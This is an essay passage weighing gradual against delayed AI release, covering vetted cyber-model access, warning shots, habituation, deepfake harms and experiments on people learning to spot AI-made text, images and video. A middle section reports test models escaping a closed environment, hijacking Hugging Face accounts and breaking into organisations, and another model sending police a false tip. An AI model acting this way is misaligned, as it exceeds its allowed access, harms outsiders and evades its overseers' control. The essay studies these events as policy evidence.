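OpenAI restricted what users could do with its models more than it restricted access to the models themselves. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, in which the model refuses fewer security requests from users who verify their identity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began widening the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

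OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack on a published flaw, but it will write one for a vetted defender. It still refuses to run the attack against a live system for that defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group from May, will run it. OpenAI presents this as iterative deployment. It combines both approaches, since the public gets the model but only vetted users get its more dangerous abilities.

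The results include one of the few signs that an early repair stopped an attack. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where hackers demonstrate new attacks, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that contestants had planned to use flaws that Mozilla had just patched.

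Later in the year OpenAI became more restrictive with its strongest systems. In August it delayed a model called Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had begun to fix. OpenAI had also sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Including patches is a sensible response to the shortage of maintainers, although somebody still has to check them.

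### How long the head start lasted

The public got a model that scored close to Mythos Preview on one test much sooner than Anthropic's plans implied. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor 66.6%, according to techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing and two months after Mythos went into internal use.

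The buffer may have lasted longer than two weeks. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than carrying out a whole attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The public version of GPT-5.5 also refuses many of the requests an attacker would make. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it still expected many rivals to need another 6 to 12 months to build models of the same class. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, then disabled customers' access after the American government imposed export controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

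Even so, no single company could decide how long defenders would have to prepare, because OpenAI's release schedule mattered as much as Anthropic's restraint. That restraint also left many defenders waiting. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios reports that frontier models were also frequently refusing many defenders' requests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that by November some researchers were complaining that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who could strip the safeguards from openly available models. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion (OpenAI) to six months of subsidised access for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

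### Harms that nobody can patch

Software flaws suit this approach because someone is responsible for the code. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, the fix benefits even users who have never heard of Mythos. They still have to install the update, and Anthropic urged developers to be more persistent with those who don't.

A voice-cloning scam exploits a mother's trust in her daughter, not a software flaw that a maintainer could fix. But experts can still protect people when money is being transferred. At one bank in the Glasswing project, Mythos helped to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The customer didn't need to get better at recognising fraud. Banks have less evidence of fraud when payments are smaller and made in cash, like those Del Mastro's family made, so the family's own habits matter more.

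Persuasion is harder still to defend against, because it needn't involve a payment or any other step that an institution can block. For AI-made election propaganda, Bernardi and colleagues suggest criminalising interference and making social media users prove they are human. Platforms could label or remove fakes, and in extreme cases a government could rerun the election. These measures would reduce deception or repair some of its effects, but voters would still have to judge any propaganda that got through. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also suggest public awareness campaigns, which, like staff training against phishing, depend on people changing their behaviour.

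### Awareness without release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving selected partners access does little for public awareness, and this objection is strongest here. Supporters of delay can reply that people can learn about a capability from demonstrations and news reports. Bernardi and colleagues want educators, governments and journalists to keep explaining what advanced AI can do. They also want governments to set up systems for reporting incidents, so that one victim's experience can warn others.

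Glasswing gives this reply some support. Anthropic reports that the project prompted many other organisations to check their own code with models that were already public. If so, Altman's claim that people take notice only after a release does not hold for security professionals. But they had good reason to pay attention, and Anthropic has an interest in saying its announcement worked.

Demonstrations also have a credibility problem. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without details. But publishing those details before maintainers had fixed the flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly solved this by publishing a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets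 outsiders check later that the company had not altered its record. Experts who are willing to wait may accept this, but it won't persuade a sceptical public before the details are released.

A demonstration of voice cloning could be much simpler. A broadcaster could clone a presenter's voice on air, with permission, and tell viewers to hang up and call back if a relative asks for money. Viewers would not need access to the software. Glasswing does not show whether viewers would follow the advice, because its partners were organisations whose job was to act on warnings.

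## The case that exposure does not protect, or dulls vigilance

Gradual release and advance preparation both depend on people acting once they know about a danger. Supporters of gradual release expect the public to act after encountering it, while supporters of delay expect banks, software firms and governments to act after a warning. Some critics think institutions barely respond even to large shocks. Others think people who encounter a danger in small steps get used to it. Another objection is moral: early AI systems hurt some people so that others can learn.

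### Warning shots

In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is a harmful event large enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, doubts that governments would make good use of one. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls urging people in the effective altruism movement to press governments on biological risks after Covid, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a germ in ways that can make it more dangerous. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the world was nowhere near a global ban on such research, and the American government was still funding risky work.

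Soares thinks this should have been an easy case. Public money often pays for the research, and few people have much to gain from it. By contrast, AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. If a pandemic could not get governments to act on the easier problem, a small AI accident is unlikely to get them to act on AI.

The best replies to Soares came from readers of his post. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the millennium bug, asteroids and the Soviet nuclear weapons that the United States helped to secure under the Nunn-Lugar programme. Officials dealt with some of these before anything went wrong. The reader thought responses depend on factors such as whether a danger affects decision-makers personally, whether the harm comes all at once, and whether officials already have options available.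 A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of those problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Another reader pointed out that campaigners outside effective altruism expect significant legislation to take six to ten years.

Later events fit that timetable. The White House ordered new restrictions on gain-of-function research in May 2025, but Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a policy. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It ends federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, which is far from the global ban Soares had in mind. According to a footnote in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*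 (2026), stopping all such work by American organisations would take new legislation. Microbiologists quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* object that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, so people still disagree about the lesson.

The shock did eventually lead an institution to act, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Soares. But six years would be far too slow for AI. Only about two months after Anthropic first used Claude Mythos internally, OpenAI released a model that scored nearly as well on one hacking test.

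Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, offers an explanation for inaction that doesn't depend on slow bureaucracies. His *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person was looking to the others for a sign that it was all right to be alarmed.

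A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky argues that AI will never provide such a signal. He says people can always respond to an impressive result by saying the task was easier than they had thought, and experts will keep disagreeing until very near the end. The smoke experiment raises doubts about Altman's hope of getting the world to experience a new capability, since the students experienced the smoke directly. It suggests that people who encounter AI with other people may learn from one another to stay calm.

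One commenter replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so training might work even when the signal is unclear. This is a good argument for drills, such as a bank staging a deepfake call for its staff. It doesn't support exposure to real deepfake calls, which put the families who receive them in danger.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested both arguments. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, as Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* records.

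Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach meant, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes one expert who saw the breach as proof of catastrophic risk. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thought that people who called the AI "rogue" were mistaking a faulty reward, on a task OpenAI had set, for autonomy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

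The facts left room for this dispute. One answer in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes a demanding standard: an AI that subverts its security in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. OpenAI's models did get around their security. But OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests for the test, and had prompted them to pursue advanced attacks, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

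Disagreement among experts did not stop American officials from opening investigations and drafting bills. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, calls the response a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" but suspects that a lot of it may be churn. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that President Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in favour of a voluntary framework. At the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after an incident.

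The companies changed course faster. In 2022, a reader of Soares's post had suggested that a warning shot might persuade leading developers to slow down even if policy stayed the same. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

An earlier, smaller incident did not serve as a warning because nobody recognised it as one. OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, researchers told Reuters (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). OpenAI missed the probing at the time and later admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

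Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks this is the usual pattern. She argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a shock moves people who have already worked out what it would mean. ChatGPT alarmed her at once because she had spent years thinking about what a talking computer would imply. On this account, small AI harms would leave most rules unchanged for years, and any rules that changed quickly would be ones somebody had prepared in advance. Supporters of gradual release expect the harms themselves to get people working on new rules, while supporters of delay expect institutions to act on a credible warning before any harm occurs.

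### Getting used to it

Altman himself has described how quickly alarm about AI fades. In the a16z interview where he credited ChatGPT with making people care about AI, he recalled that when computers passed the Turing test, popularly understood as holding a conversation that seems human, "the world freaked out for like a week, two weeks," and then carried on as before. He concluded that societies are much more adaptable than people think. But people may also stop reacting because something no longer surprises them, which doesn't make them any safer.

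Researchers who study fisheries and wildlife call this a shifting baseline. People compare conditions with those they remember, so a long decline looks like a series of fairly ordinary years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They counted how many of 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 mentioned the weather, in each county each week. They then compared each week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could see whether people still remarked on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

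In cold conditions, temperatures 3 °C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after about five years of similar cold. Humid heat stopped drawing extra comment even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

The researchers next asked whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures or had only stopped talking about them. They scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on the conditions but were no happier in them. Altman's observation about the Turing test doesn't show whether people adapted or just stopped reacting, because he mentions only the reaction and not the harm.

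The comparison between temperature and AI has limits. Mood is a crude measure of adaptation, since someone who buys a heater may still be unhappy about the cold. People can't do much about the temperature, but they can guard against voice-cloning scams by agreeing on a family password. Moore and colleagues also warn that people may be slower to get used to acute events such as storms and floods, and losing money to a cloned voice is more like a flood than a gradual change in temperature. AI also changes markedly within months, so if people judged it by what was normal two to eight years ago, it would keep startling them. Altman's remark about a fortnight suggests that they adjust much faster, but it is an impression and he offered no data.

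The official reaction in 2026 also grew, whereas quick habituation would have made it shrink. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a public response that began only weeks after the first incidents. That response then produced as many new AI laws, bills and lawsuits worldwide in September and October as several earlier years had. California's attorney general first investigated the Hugging Face breach and by the end of September was investigating "incidents" in the plural. But these events cover only a few months, and Moore and colleagues found habituation over years.

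Gradual change may also prevent anyone from weighing the total risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A long series of small AI releases has no obvious moment for such a check, and each release that goes well makes the next warning sound more alarmist. Suppose each of 20 releases carries an independent 1% chance of disaster (the numbers are invented). A reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one sees nothing new and approves them all, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

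Defenders of small steps can reply that each safe release is evidence about the next. If 19 similar models have done no great harm, the twentieth is probably less dangerous than people feared at the start, and engineers who change little at a time are more likely to catch a fault. This reasoning is sound as long as the models are similar, but it doesn't apply to the first one that can do something much worse.

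Regulators can also avoid a shifting baseline by adopting a written, fixed one. Moore and colleagues projected American temperatures to 2100 under high emissions. The warming was very large compared with the 1981–2010 average, but barely above zero compared with the shifting baseline people seem to use. Similarly, a safety standard that compared every new AI model with those of 2023 would show how much had changed since then.

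If people were becoming habituated to AI scams, they would report them less often and pay less attention to them, while losses stayed level or rose. If Altman is right that people adapt, worry and losses should fall together. Habituation also implies that repeated warnings wear off, which would make it harder to keep the public alert through a long delay. And it implies that a sudden jump in capability would alarm people more than the same change spread over several years, so gradual release might weaken the reaction its supporters want.

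### Who pays for the lesson

A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but when society learns from early AI harms, one person gets hurt and other people get the protection. Del Mastro's family lost money, while readers of the article about her learned about code words without losing any.

People whose faces appear in deepfakes can fare even worse. Katie Notopoulos, a technology journalist at Business Insider, joined Sora when it launched in September 2025 and, as an experiment, let any user put her likeness in a video. Strangers made about a hundred, she told WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* Some videos catered to fetishes involving feet, pregnancy or overeating, and Sora's ban on explicitly sexual content did not stop them. She said she felt "deeply grossed out", and that no other social platform had let people do this so fast and in such quantity.

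Notopoulos had consented to more than most people would, choosing the open setting for her reporting and leaving it on afterwards as an experiment. Martin Luther King Jr. could not consent, and users made so many videos of him that his family and OpenAI announced a ban on his likeness two weeks after the launch. Staying off the app doesn't offer much protection. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told WBUR that someone can copy a person from one image and a few seconds of speech, using other software that has fewer safeguards.

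An AI video can also harm someone who isn't in it. Інше ТВ reports that an Arizona appeals court overturned a defendant's sentence because it had been influenced by an AI video in which the dead victim appeared to speak.

Better public judgment would not have helped Notopoulos. Sora was an app for AI-made videos, so the people watching her in them presumably knew they were fake. Being able to spot fakes protects viewers from deception, but it doesn't help a woman whose face strangers have put into sexual material, because her distress doesn't depend on anyone believing the material is real.

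Farid also said such harms were no surprise. People were using Sora exactly as experts knew they would, he said, whereas some technologies have consequences that nobody could have foreseen. If so, OpenAI could have learned the same lesson without harm to the people in the videos.

Altman's best answer is that less careful rivals would soon have released similar tools anyway. Farid finds this a strange argument from a company that expects to make a lot of money. Whatever the company's motive, the argument holds only if Sora prevented more harm later than it caused at the time. Altman told a16z that he expects "some really bad stuff to happen" because of AI, after which society will develop guardrails. He did not say who would be harmed or whether anyone would compensate them.

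OpenAI could have taught much of the same lesson with less harm to others. Notopoulos recommends that people try making fake videos without using their own faces, to see how easy it is and how good the results look, and Farid agrees. An app that blocked depictions of real people would still let users learn this. The objection is therefore stronger against the way OpenAI released Sora than against gradual release in general.

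Holding models back doesn't guarantee the consent of the people affected either. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), in July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam. In both cases the developers were running the models themselves, so delaying a public release would not have protected the outsiders.

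If this objection is right, losses from deception may fall as AI becomes familiar, but harm to people depicted in sexual deepfakes should not fall just because the public has learned what AI can do. Supporters of gradual release expect society to adapt to both harms, while supporters of delay expect a head start to protect people. Anthropic gave its head start to organisations that could repair software or stop payments, but no similar repair can prevent someone's face from being used in a deepfake. A delay would only postpone that harm unless somebody used the time to block such videos or to make creating and sharing them illegal.

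## Whether people learn to recognise AI-made content by meeting it

If people get better at recognising AI-made content as they encounter more of it, losses from deception could fall as AI becomes familiar. Experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, five people who often write with AI were very hard to fool, but in another, frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used it. Much of the disagreement is explained by differences in the kind of contact people had with AI and whether anyone told them when they were wrong.

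### Five readers who were hard to fool

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each batch of 60 contained 30 published articles and 30 that an AI had written to the same headlines. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five readers who often wrote or edited with AI caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. Across all five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

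Nobody trained the experienced readers or told them which answers were right, so they must have already had the skill. They knew particular words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when in fact people make more mistakes.

This is good evidence that contact with AI can teach recognition without any instruction, but the sample is tiny, and Russell and colleagues partly chose it for its ability. One of the five readers had stood out in a pilot test. To find more like that one, the researchers recruited ten frequent AI users who had experience of editing AI text. Five of the ten passed a short test on articles that had fooled most of the pilot group, and four of those scored at least 90% on the first batch. The 93% therefore comes from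 the same batch the researchers used to decide who counted as an expert. On the next batch, which is a fairer test, the five caught 94% of articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 10% false alarms. So the skill was real, but six of the ten recruits did not qualify despite having the right background.

Occupation might also explain the result, since most of the five edit or write for a living. But three of the four inexperienced readers also worked with text, including a writer and a copywriter. The fourth worked in finance and used AI every day, though not for writing. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their results suggest that neither working with text nor using a chatbot daily is enough to make someone good at recognising AI writing.

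### Czech readers with and without feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and with a degree. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages, about 100 words long. Both passages continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o, and the participant had to pick the human one. The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. One group got corrective feedback after every pair, with both passages labelled on the screen, and the other learned their scores only at the end.

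The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. This gap of nearly ten points reflects a better ability to tell human and AI writing apart. One passage in every pair was written by a human, so participants could not raise their scores by distrusting everything. Each pair was also new to them, so they could not rely on remembered answers.

People who practised without feedback were no better at the end of the session than at the start, but for those who received feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. How often people used AI in daily life made no detectable difference in either group.

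Feedback seems to have worked by correcting false beliefs. Participants tended to assume that a person had written the passage they found easier to read, but about 70% of the time that was the AI passage. Feedback weakened this tendency but did not remove it. Participants who received no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below chance at the highest confidence level.

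These results can be reconciled with those of the five expert readers. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose. An editor who works on AI text knows that AI wrote it and has to look closely at what is wrong with it, so every job provides a labelled example. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also knows where the answer came from but has little reason to study the prose. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment measured how closely people had read AI text. The English articles were also several hundred words long, which gave readers many more chances to notice something than a 100-word passage did.

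Even specialists recognise some types of AI text much better than others. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who research or work with language models to judge whether texts in their native languages were AI-written. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across nine languages. It was almost perfect on Chinese questions and answers, but about chance on Arabic dialect tweets (50%) and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles (51%). Wang and colleagues point out that tweets are short and that models are trained on so much Wikipedia text that they imitate it well. Many of these figures rest on a single annotator, and no ordinary readers took the same tests. Even so, experience can help people recognise AI text only when it differs noticeably from human writing.

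### Portraits, easy and hard

A much larger study found much higher scores for pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people online between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged 20 portraits, ten real and ten generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, with feedback only on four practice pictures. The average score was 85.2%. Calling every portrait fake would have scored 50%, so these people could tell the difference.

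People who reported more frequent exposure to AI scored somewhat higher. The rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they match, was 0.25 for people on phones and 0.13 for people on computers. Other factors may explain much of this weak link. For example, younger people scored higher and also reported more exposure. When Kim and Kim adjusted for age, confidence and several other factors among phone users, exposure had a standardised effect of only 0.07, compared with 0.28 for confidence and −0.40 for age. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who are good at spotting fakes may notice more of them and so report more exposure.

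Earlier researchers often found people close to chance on AI faces, while Kim and Kim's participants scored 85%. Kim and Kim warn against taking the difference as a sign that the public has learned, because they tested each person once, on one set of pictures. Their participants had also chosen to play what was presented as a game, which may have attracted people who were good at it.

The choice of pictures can greatly affect how well people do. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a similar online test with pictures of men and women from the image generator Midjourney, and 165 people averaged 54%. Those who came back for further sessions improved only slightly. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, while Kim and Kim asked each generator to describe a real portrait and then recreate it from the description. Even within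 Pavão's harder set, accuracy ranged from 26% on one image to 87% on another. A scammer who needs a convincing profile picture can also discard the bad attempts, so 54% may be the better guide to fraud.

### Watching the same clips twice

A newer experiment seems to show that feedback helps people recognise deepfake videos, but its design allows another explanation. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 video clips with sound, half of them deepfakes, and told them after each answer whether the clip was real. The participants then judged the same 40 clips again in a new order. They later repeated the procedure with 40 clips from a second collection.

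Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. Participants caught more deepfakes the second time and still mistook about a quarter of real clips for fakes. This suggests better discernment, but participants had already seen the answers and, as Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge, may have remembered some of them.

Even with that help, people got nearly a third of the clips wrong on the second viewing. They changed about one in five of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. They rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy.

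The order of the two collections offers a rough test of whether the skill carried over to new clips. People had received feedback on the whole first collection before they started the second, yet they began the second at 59.5%, below the 63.3% at which they had begun the first. The second collection may just be harder, because its lighting, poses and video quality are more varied. That could have masked some learning, but these figures provide no evidence that the learning was large.

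Feedback probably helped the Czech readers more than the video viewers because it showed them a human passage and an AI passage side by side, both labelled, so they could look for the difference. The video viewers learned only whether a clip was real or fake, and had to work out whether the face, the voice or the match between them should have given it away. The clips also came from collections published in 2020 and 2021, so the experiment is weak evidence about the video generators that people meet now.

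### Lessons with examples

Teachers can explain why an image is real or fake, which a label alone does not. In *Generative AI Literacy Training*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 American intelligence analysts before and after a half-hour presentation. An expert showed them 50 AI-made images and seven real ones and pointed out telltale flaws, such as malformed hands and impossible shadows. Half the analysts judged one set of pictures before the lesson and another after it, and the other half judged the sets in reverse order, so an easier second set could not explain the result. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Because only 32 people took part, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

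Shorter lessons may help too. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 192 people studied a few example images between two tests. They recognised 42% of AI images in the first test and 56% in the second, and their accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%. But the study had no comparison group that took both tests without seeing the examples, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

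People seem to need examples to learn to spot fakes. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a written checklist of visual flaws, with no pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. This is a problem for leaflets on how to spot fakes, but not for leaflets about family passwords.

Learners need examples but not access to the generator, which also weakens one argument for release. A developer could keep an image model private and publish a few hundred labelled pictures from it. However, the people in these experiments had agreed to sit through a lesson, and Altman's complaint that the public ignores what it can't use applies to lessons as much as to warnings.

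### When the generator changes

Learning to recognise AI-made content can protect people over several years only if what they learn from one system works on the next. Russell and colleagues had an unplanned chance to test this when OpenAI released its o1 models during their experiments. These models reason at length before answering, and none of the five expert readers had encountered a model that did this so well. The researchers gave the readers articles written by o1-pro, the most capable version. They then paid the readers to write down the clues they relied on, and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues.

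The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each reader caught, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. It leaves out a batch of paraphrased GPT-4o articles; the paraphrasing made little difference.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro avoiding known clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
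| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |

Four of the five readers still recognised AI text very well, even when the model had their own list of clues. Reader 3 did far worse, having come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, when o1-pro used plenty of both. Reader 2 had a similar but milder problem with Claude, after relying heavily on a list of typical AI words that fitted OpenAI's models better.

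Reader 3 had qualified with 54 correct answers out of 60, exactly the pass mark, but then caught every one of Claude's articles, so there was little warning that the reader's rule would stop working. Because nobody told the readers how they were doing, Reader 3 could not find out when it did. A few corrections might have been enough to fix the rule. People who learned to recognise AI text a year ago and have had no feedback since could be in the same position.

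The other four readers outvoted Reader 3, so the failure did not show in the majority vote. A newsroom can ask five people to look at a suspicious article, but someone who answers a phone call usually has to decide alone.

The change from GPT-4o to o1-pro in late 2024 was also only one step. People who were already exceptionally good at recognising AI-made content could still recognise it when it came from a new kind of model, but this doesn't establish how many such changes their skill would survive.

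Faces made by newer generators have sometimes been easier to recognise as AI-made. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Each person saw pictures from only one generator, before and after a short video lesson with practice questions. For some people the lesson covered the flaws of all five generators, and for others it covered only the generator they were tested on. The table shows average accuracy when people judged one picture at a time.

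| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Specific lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Pictures from the oldest generator were the hardest to recognise as AI-made. Guo and colleagues think this is because pictures from the two newest systems often look too polished, which untrained people notice, while the signs in older ones are small details such as skin texture or mismatched earrings. This helps the public only as long as newer pictures keep the polished look. A company could train its system to avoid that look, or a user could discard the pictures that have it.

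The lessons carried over less well than one might infer from the raw scores. General advice had almost no effect on how well people recognised GPT-5's output, and it made people about seven points worse at recognising Stable Diffusion 3.5's, perhaps because it sent them looking for flaws that those pictures seldom had. Specific lessons worked much better on both. If that pattern holds, people will need a new lesson for each important generator, based on a study of its output.

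Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem. Guo and colleagues retested 342 participants after five months, longer than most experiments of this kind last, and found no significant decline in accuracy. But about a third of the original participants did not return, and those who did saw images from the same generator, including some of the same pictures. People can apparently remember for five months how to spot one system's fakes, but the experiment did not test whether that memory helps with a system they haven't seen.

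Improvements in generators may also reduce older people's accuracy more than younger people's. In Kim and Kim's experiment, phone users recognised 88% of Imagen 3's portraits but only 80% of ChatGPT-4o's. Accuracy fell with each additional year of age, by about 0.5 points for Imagen 3 and 0.8 for ChatGPT-4o. A 30-year age difference therefore meant a drop of about 14 points for Imagen 3 and 23 for ChatGPT-4o. Average accuracy across the whole population could stay the same while older people became easier to deceive.

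### What would separate exposure from teaching

The evidence that people learn to recognise AI-made content is strongest for feedback, because Milička and colleagues assigned it at random and tested people on new material. The evidence that working closely with AI helps comes mostly from a few unusually able readers. There is little evidence that passive contact helps. Reported exposure was only weakly linked to recognising AI-made portraits, and general AI use was not linked to recognising AI-written Czech text. Heiding's study of cloned voices also offers little support for passive contact.

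People rarely get feedback in ordinary life on whether they have judged content correctly, but there are exceptions. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI ask one another whether pictures are AI-made, and some employers run phishing drills and tell staff when they have fallen for a fake email. Labels on AI-made posts might also help people learn as they scroll, particularly if they guessed before seeing the label. Platforms could test this cheaply.

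A proper test of gradual release would have to assign exposure at random and measure its effects over time. Researchers could give one group a social media feed with unlabelled AI pictures, voices and videos mixed into it for three months. A second group would get the same feed but guess which items were fake and learn the answers, a third would spend the time making such items with AI tools, and a fourth would see a feed with no AI content. Everyone would then judge whether new items were real or fake. The fakes would come from the generators used in the feed and from one released after the three months. Repeating the test a year later would show whether any effect lasted. Hashmi and colleagues have called for some of this, including new clips, longer gaps and a design that separates the effect of feedback from that of repetition.

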